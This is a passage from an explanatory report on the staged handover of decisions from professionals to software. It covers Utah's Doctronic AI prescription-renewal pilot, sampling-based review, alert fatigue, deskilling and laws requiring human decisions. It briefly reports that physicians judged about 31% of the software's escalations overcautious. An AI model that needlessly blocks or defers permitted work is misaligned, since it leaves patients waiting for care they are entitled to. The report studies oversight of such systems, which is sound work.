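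All of this assumes that the reviewer notices every error. The doctor described earlier caught only 30% of them, so 250 of her reviews without an objection provide about as much evidence as 75 by a perfect reviewer, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.2% to 4%. The cases must also be independent. If the software misreads every discharge letter from one hospital, reviewing 250 requests from patients of other hospitals will not reveal that fault.

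### What Utah waived

Utah has tried to write these stages into its agreement with Doctronic. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing regulator to suspend particular rules for one company. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for using software to authorise prescription renewals, which would otherwise require a licensed prescriber. It also promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software handled, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

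The software may renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national dispensing database, and escalates the request to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and either approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that software produced the renewal and can ask for a physician.

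Chlorthalidone is on the list. The man whose hospital stopped it would still have an active prescription in the dispensing data, so the software would probably detect the change only through his answer about recent illness. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed requiring a basic blood panel within 30 days of a patient's first chlorthalidone refill and a physician visit at about day 90. A basic panel measures sodium, so it might well reveal the problem, though by then he could have been taking the pills for weeks.

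The memorandum also discussed requiring access to a full medical record. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But when a patient declines both, the software and the physician reviewing its work lack the information most likely to expose a mistake.

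### The three phases

Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out the phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after it has taken effect. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and examine the system's overall performance once a year.

Having a physician review each renewal before it takes effect protects patients from any error the physician catches. Doctronic's software is still an advisory system at this stage, and the handover comes in phase two, when physicians review renewals afterwards. Later review adds information that earlier review can't provide, such as which renewals pharmacists query and what patients report after taking the drug, but it also lets errors reach patients. If phase one ended with 250 clean cases, an error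 rate of 1.2% would still be possible, and at that rate about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a wrong renewal before a physician looked. The harm would then depend on how quickly the review followed. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises review "soon after" the prescription, which is vague, and the signed agreement doesn't specify a number of hours.

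Sources differ on what the number 250 refers to. The signed agreement applies it to the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico story of January 2026, applies it to the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 of its own. The Office must still approve each move. The FAQ gives no date for the change, but the January report suggests that officials had at least planned it by then.

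The new rule is much better because it requires 250 prescriptions from each drug group. Under the old one, blood-pressure pills and antacids could have made up nearly all of the 250, and the software would have gained authority over blood thinners after a handful of cases. Now, if the software makes no errors on a group's 250 prescriptions, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is 1.2%. The original drug list has about nine classes, so if the groups match them, phase one would need roughly 2,250 prescriptions. A common drug could still make up most of a group's cases and leave a more dangerous one barely tested. For example, aspirin is in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

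The agreement names benchmarks for each phase. Phase one uses the share of requests the software approves, how often its decisions match physicians', and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. None measures harm, although Doctronic must separately report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns of. It's also hard to know what a good approval rate would be, since a system can raise its rate by approving requests it shouldn't.

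Utah's later agreements are stricter on this point. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot by Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another by Nolla Health, which makes the acne app.

| Pilot | Reviewed before effect | Reviewed after effect | Agreement needed to advance |
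|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | Every prescription in phase one, by two physicians | Every prescription in phase two | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

A pass mark of over 98% agreement in 250 requests allows four disagreements, and a system with four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. Nolla's ban on missed hard stops, the signs that a patient must go straight to a physician, is a sensible addition because it counts the dangerous errors separately. Its strength depends on how many such patients the test includes. If there are 20 and the software catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

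### The pilot's early results

The state published five months of Doctronic data in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious, according to TechTarget. Physicians therefore agreed with the software in roughly 85% of cases, or about 66 renewals and 19 escalations per 100 requests.

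For the remaining 9% of recommendations, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and may have renewed the drug after getting it, so the 9% is not an error rate. The 91% also does not show that those renewals were correct, because the physicians judged them on the information the software had gathered. If the chlorthalidone patient had forgotten to mention his hospital stay, they would have agreed with a renewal for him.

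Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If the 91% came from 200 recommendations, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%. Even honest company physicians may judge borderline cases generously, particularly when their employer can't move to the next phase without their agreement.

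Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure: at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. This figure includes second reviews, which took place when the first physician asked for more information. Because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had not agreed, this procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would have also sent second physicians a random selection of the approved renewals, without telling them which ones the first physician had approved. Doctronic would have failed Legion's first pass mark with either figure.

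Other evidence is thinner but mildly encouraging. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months after launch, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Since a physician had to approve every renewal, the absence of serious incidents mainly reflects how the software performed with a physician and is weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

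In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot had therefore spent most of its year in phase one, despite early headlines about software renewing prescriptions without doctors. Its initial term ended that month, and it can continue only with a new decision from the Office. The state's medical board had asked in April for the pilot to be suspended.

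The Office has begun an independent review of the Doctronic data, Fierce Healthcare reports. Utah has also recruited outside evaluators for newer proposals, including Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center, to assess the evidence and the ways a product might fail, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Officials still make the final decision on whether a company may take part. An independent reviewer of the Doctronic data would help most by obtaining full medical records for some of the approved patients, because rereading the same transcripts would remove the conflict of interest but not supply the missing facts.

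### Sampling after the handover

Once a system decides alone, the organisation usually relies on a random sample of its decisions to check whether the system still works. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a month, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and reviewers check 500. On average, the sample will contain 2.5 of the 50 errors, so 47 or 48 will typically go unreviewed. In about one month in twelve, the sample will contain no errors at all.

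Random samples are good at detecting large failures but slow to detect moderate ones. Suppose the organisation raises an alarm whenever reviewers find six or more errors in a month's sample.

| True error rate | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 5 | 38% |
| 2% | 10 | 93% |

If the error rate quadruples, the organisation will almost certainly know within a month or two. If it doubles, the alarm takes two to three months on average to go off, and about 130 to 150 extra wrong decisions take effect in the meantime. A lower trigger would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and the current one already has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the error rate hasn't changed.

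A fixed percentage can also give a very small sample. At 1,000 renewals a month, reviewing 10% means 100 reviews a month, so Doctronic's physicians would need two and a half years to complete 3,000. Fixing the number of reviews and letting the percentage vary would make more sense, at least until volumes are large.

Reviewers find far more errors if they concentrate on the cases likely to go wrong. The benefit agency described earlier has 9,800 routine cases with an error rate of 0.5% and 200 non-routine cases with an error rate of 20%. A random sample of 500 would contain between four and five errors on average. Checking all 200 non-routine cases and 300 routine ones would find about 41. The agency can still estimate its overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all cases. It has to keep some of the sample random, because reviewers would otherwise miss non-routine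 cases that look routine.

The system being sampled may change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. That is a reasonable response to the data, but the 91% agreement was measured before any such tuning. A looser version will approve the borderline requests that the older one escalated. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes after adoption without the scrutiny they faced before it. An organisation can guard against this by testing each new version on a fixed set of old cases, then returning to full review for the kinds of request that the new version treats differently.

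### Errors that nobody observes

Without review, an organisation learns of an error only if something else reveals it. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed may collapse a month later and go to a hospital that doesn't know software was involved. Doctronic is required to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of, so a low count could mean that few patients were harmed or that the company learned of few of the cases.

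IDx-DR has the same problem in everyday use. A specialist examines the patients it refers and soon finds out whether each referral was right. The patients it clears aren't due back for a year, so the clinic doesn't know how many cases the software missed and can't calculate its sensitivity. The trial could calculate it only because cleared participants also had the reference test, just as AITIC depended on radiologists reading the exams its software had cleared.

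Follow-up can't show whether a decision was right when the decision itself prevents the outcome, as when a lender refuses a loan or a court detains a defendant. If developers then retrain the system on observed outcomes, the new data covers only people who received loans or were released. A lender can get some of the missing information by approving a small random share of the applications it would have refused and accepting the losses, but it would be wrong for a court to release defendants it believes are dangerous just to collect data.

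The gap is easier to close for renewals. The clinic could phone a random 2% of patients one month after an automatic renewal, ask about hospital visits and arrange a blood test if one is needed for the drug. It could also compare its renewals with hospital admissions. Both checks would find errors that a physician reading the software's notes would miss, though neither would prove that the drug caused a particular admission.

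### Taking authority back

A staged handover also needs rules for reversing it. In Utah, either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The Office says that missing a benchmark stops a pilot from advancing. But the signed agreement sets no error rate or number of injuries at which the software would lose authority it already had.

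Leaving officials to judge when to stop an automated system gives them flexibility, but they must then decide during an incident, with a company arguing that the case was exceptional and patients used to getting renewals in minutes. Robodebt continued for years after a tribunal had begun to reject its method, in part because no set number of rulings obliged anyone to stop. A written trigger makes delay harder to excuse. It might be a single serious injury that review traces to a wrong renewal for a blood thinner, or it could be a run of bad monthly samples for an antacid.

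A regulator can withdraw only part of a system's authority. Utah removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's list and left the rest of the pilot unchanged. Organising authority by medication group makes this easier, because the state can return one group to review before decisions take effect, without changing the others.

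Returning to full human review requires enough staff to do the work. Suppose physicians spend three minutes on each review. Checking 500 of 10,000 monthly renewals takes 25 hours, while checking all of them takes 500. If the system develops a fault after the organisation has let those physicians go, it will have to either leave the faulty system running or make thousands of patients wait. The handover plan should include the staffing for a full return to review and a date on which the organisation will try it.

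## Professional trust and skill before and after a handover

A return to full human review works only if the reviewers can still do the job. In the earlier stages, the organisation also needs professionals to take the system's flags seriously. People use "loss of trust" to describe several problems. Professionals may stop believing the flags because most have been wrong, or they may distrust the institution that imposed the system on them. The public may also stop trusting professionals who defer to software. A more accurate system mostly helps with the first problem, and won't satisfy a doctor who is angry that nobody consulted her.

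Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do. Too little trust leaves a good system underused, and too much leads to automation bias. The right amount also varies between cases. The renewals software deserves a good deal of trust on a patient whose health hasn't changed in years, and very little on one who left hospital last week. Teaching people about AI may not be enough to match their trust to the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's erroneous advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

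### Alerts that are mostly false

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop examining alerts after receiving too many. In the earlier clinic example, where 1% of cases need attention, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises about 11 false alerts for every correct one. A nurse who spends five minutes on each alert will therefore work for about an hour to find one real case.

That hour may be worthwhile if the condition is serious, but it won't feel worthwhile to someone who has just checked eleven false alerts and has other patients waiting. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut false alerts by 90%, and nearly half of all alerts would then be correct. Raising the sensitivity to 99% instead would leave about 10 in 11 alerts false.

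Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. If 11 in 12 alerts are false, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override about 92% of them.

Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, checked whether clinicians' overrides were reasonable. Clinicians had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts, and reviewers considered only about half of the overrides they examined appropriate. Many of the alerts were useless, but clinicians also dismissed some they should have heeded.

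Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, vary widely in quality. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used commercial model on patients at a Michigan hospital system. It raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a different system, TREWS, at five hospitals, where clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The two studies defined their cases differently and neither assigned the software at random, but a plausible reason staff kept looking at TREWS alerts is that they confirmed more than one in three of those they evaluated.

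Showing doctors fewer or better-sorted alerts seems to help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two US hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One interrupted doctors the same way for every interaction, while the other sorted the interactions by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them, compared with 10% at the other, though they still rejected most of these alerts at both.

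Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance, but clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit of reducing reminders just by not repeating them to the same doctor about the same patient.

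### After people see a system err

False alerts wear people down gradually, but a single visible mistake can also put them off a system. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, using facts from their applications. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

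A strong reaction to one error can be sensible outside the laboratory, because an automated rule that mishandles one casual worker's income will mishandle everyone with similar earnings, while a tired official's mistake may never recur. In the experiments, however, participants had seen enough forecasts to tell which source was better, and they lost money by abandoning the model.

Later work shows that the aversion has limits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more willing to use the model, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. National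 security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The adjustment result is a problem for handovers, because professionals can no longer adjust each output once the software has final decision authority. A clinic might keep some of the benefit by letting its doctors choose which medicines the software may renew, or where to set the deferral threshold. These experiments didn't test whether control over the rules reassures people as much as control over individual cases.

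### The Utah Medical Licensing Board's objection

The dispute over Utah's prescription pilot concerned consultation and clinical oversight as well as accuracy. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement with Doctronic only once the software was live. It also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes the board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, who was speaking for himself, on the message the board received: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

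The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. It pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that officials had adopted many of their suggestions. The department described the board's role as advisory and objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting. It also invited them to examine the pilot's data, especially how often physicians agreed with the software.

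The reply is reasonable about the pilot's first phase but does less to address concerns about the later ones. Good agreement figures also don't resolve a complaint about being left out. On the other hand, the board described how refills should work, but in practice many clinicians approve them in a hurry. Doctors also have an interest in who else may prescribe, so earlier consultation might not have won them over.

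The Utah Medical Board ratified the letter unanimously on 21 May, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two public members who hadn't signed it were present. One physician member said he appreciated the integration of AI but was concerned about how the state had implemented it. At a June session, also recorded in the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and doesn't cover autonomous use. A physician assistant on the board complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it.

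The dispute spread beyond Utah in July, when 11 organisations asked the Federation to push state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) cites the Utah pilot as the latest example.

Utah handled Nolla Health's acne pilot differently. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This gives the board some control over the evidence, which a briefing after launch could not have provided.

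### Patients' trust in doctors who use AI

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors whose advertisements didn't mention AI, even if the doctors used it only for administration. The differences were small, and people may be more forgiving of a doctor they already know.

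A handover may also give patients fewer chances to get to know a doctor. In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary on the Utah pilot, Michelle Mello warns that patients who no longer see a physician to renew a prescription lose an opportunity for preventive care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. That seems a real loss for patients who would have made the appointment. Others would have gone without the medicine, and Mello also argues that the pilot deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to reach a prescriber.

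### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Professionals can also lose skill when software does part of their work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspicious tissue on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5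 percentage points, or 16 to 105 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 colonoscopies.

Each participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told GI & Hepatology News. A possible mechanism is that doctors search less of the screen when they expect the software to draw a box. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on.

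Still, other things changed between the two periods the study compared. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the heavier workload may have made doctors more tired. Doctors also found adenomas in about 25% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, below the earlier unaided rate. They may have been searching less carefully in every examination, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

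The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but chance could explain part of it. A centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without new software.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

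| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. However, the result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

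The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work while the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it didn't improve their results. Some doctors found its alert sound disturbing, and false markings can be tiring.

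A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, but the study ran for three years, during which doctors may have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal rather than proof, which seems about right. The evidence justifies measuring doctors' unaided performance but is too limited to predict how much skill they will lose.

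### Skill on deferred cases

All of these doctors were still doing whole colonoscopies. After a partial handover, professionals stop doing the routine cases and so have less practice for the difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so, but still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

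The renewals clinic's choice of threshold depended on its doctor's skill. Of the 100 requests with the lowest confidence scores, the software got 23 wrong and the doctor got 12 wrong. At $400 per error, sending these requests to her saved $4,400 and cost $600 in reviews. If lack of practice raised her errors to 20, sending them to her would save only $1,200, and the reviews would still cost $600. At 22 errors, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

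The clinic might then conclude that the software is better at everything and stop deferring cases to the doctor. On current performance that would be the right choice, but the handover would have caused the doctor's decline. If the software later failed, nobody at the clinic would be able to do its work well.

One remedy is to mix some routine requests into the doctor's queue, without the software's answers, and have her decide them for practice. The software's decision would still take effect unless she disagreed and a second doctor sided with her. At $6 a review, 50 requests a month would cost $300, plus the second opinions. The clinic would also learn whether her error rate was rising. Trainees probably need more practice than this, because they have to see many normal cases before they can recognise an abnormal one.

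### Who answers for the decision

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the controls had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators misread the situation and received much of the blame.

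A doctor with 45 seconds to approve a renewal is in a similar position. Her name is on it, but she has little chance to find the discharge letter. Legal risk may also push her towards agreeing with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow flags she doubts, which makes her less useful as a check.

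Once the system has final decision authority, there may be no clinician who made the decision. HealthDay reports that the acne app's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them. Elish's argument applies even more strongly to someone who never saw the case. The pharmacist may be the first human to handle such a prescription. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note, raises the question of how the pharmacist's own legal responsibility applies when AI made the renewal decision.

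Utah's agreement with Doctronic protects the state more clearly than it protects patients. The company must compensate Utah for any liability costs the state incurs, according to The ASCO Post. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, Stanford Health Policy reports. A patient can sue, but it is uncertain whether a court would hold the company to a doctor's standard. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it to them. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, but this would help an injured patient only if the company were liable.

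Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing AI systems that work like clinicians, TechTarget reports. A licensing board could then suspend a system as it would a doctor. A licence wouldn't compensate anybody, though, so an organisation that hands over a decision should also accept liability for it in writing before the system starts. Clinicians would remain responsible for the cases they decide themselves. This would be fairer to them and give the organisation a financial reason to count the system's errors.

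### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Many fighter pilots have accepted software that can take the controls away from them. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. By the early 2020s, the Air Force was crediting it with saving more than ten pilots.

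The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying. The software therefore acts only when a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

A system that can only warn the pilot has to do so earlier than a system that can act would need to intervene, because the pilot needs time to react. If a jet is descending at 200 metres per second and the pilot needs two seconds to respond, the warning has to come 400 metres higher. Pilots often fly low on purpose, so many of the earlier warnings would be false alarms. Giving the software authority to act lets it intervene later and less often. It also protects a pilot who is unconscious.

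Ho and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service. The pilots generally trusted it while keeping a healthy scepticism, and reports of lives saved strengthened that trust. The researchers also thought that the cockpit display, which shows when the system is close to acting, might change how pilots fly, for instance if they used it as a guide to how low they could go.

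Prescription software can't copy the F-16 system's timing rule, since there is no last second at which a competent doctor would certainly have acted. The F-16 system's authority is also one-sided, because it can only steer the plane away from the ground, and a pilot can override it. A closer medical equivalent would be software that blocks a drug order only when the dose is so high that no doctor would have intended it. Such software would rarely intervene, and when it did, the doctor would usually be glad.

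## When the law requires a person to decide

The law can bar an organisation from giving software the final decision, even when there is good evidence that the software makes fewer errors than staff. Some laws entitle the affected person to have a human step in afterwards, while others allow only a qualified professional to issue a refusal. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build software that people can supervise. Several European countries limit which decisions public agencies may automate, or which kinds of software they may use to do so. A decision can fall under more than one of these rules, and complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the rest.

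### Human intervention on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, one made without meaningful human involvement, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly serious effect.

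Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that it works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For health data and other sensitive categories, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

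When one of these exceptions applies, human review comes after the decision and only for people who ask. If software wrongly refuses 3,000 people and 10% of them ask for review, the other 2,700 wrong refusals stand.

The UK had the same rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

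The difference matters most to businesses that handle ordinary financial or employment data. A lender in Munich that wants software to decide loan applications on its own must show that this is necessary for the contract, or get explicit consent. A lender in Manchester needs only a lawful basis for using the data, which can be its legitimate interests, but it must tell applicants about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The UK still prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, when they use health data or other sensitive categories of data, so a health insurer has gained much less freedom than a lender.

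Police and other law-enforcement bodies have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which came fully into force on the same day. These cover only decisions with an adverse effect. A force may omit the usual safeguards, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Compulsory review makes sense here because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review.

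### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. A comparison by the law firm William Fry shows that the proposal replaces the right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations. The proposal also lets an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

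The second change probably matters more. A bank could nearly always pay someone to read a loan application, so on a strict reading of "necessary" it could hardly ever use the contract exception. European regulators have read the word narrowly, but less strictly than that. In their 2018 guidance, they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Under the Commission's version, being able to hire more readers would no longer count against the employer.

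It is then hard to see what the necessity test would still exclude. The Commission's draft preamble only partly answers this, by stating that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The test would then compare automated methods with each other, no longer with a human decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the change gives organisations much more discretion and turns a prohibition into a conditional permission.

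Member states initially dropped the Commission's version of Article 22 in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A weaker amendment to Article 22 followed in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the second compromise left the prohibition and the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the point about contracts into recital 38, a paragraph of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later revision of recital 38 restates the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions.

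The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can't begin talks with the European Parliament until it settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The original Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree on a text.

### Refusals that only a clinician may make

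Many US insurers require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorization, before giving a treatment. The insurer often has to judge whether the treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make the decision, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

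Other states have followed with narrower or broader versions. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws Limiting Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the laws in Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington.

| Law | In force from | What software may not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity |
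| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Deny prior authorization for lack of medical necessity |
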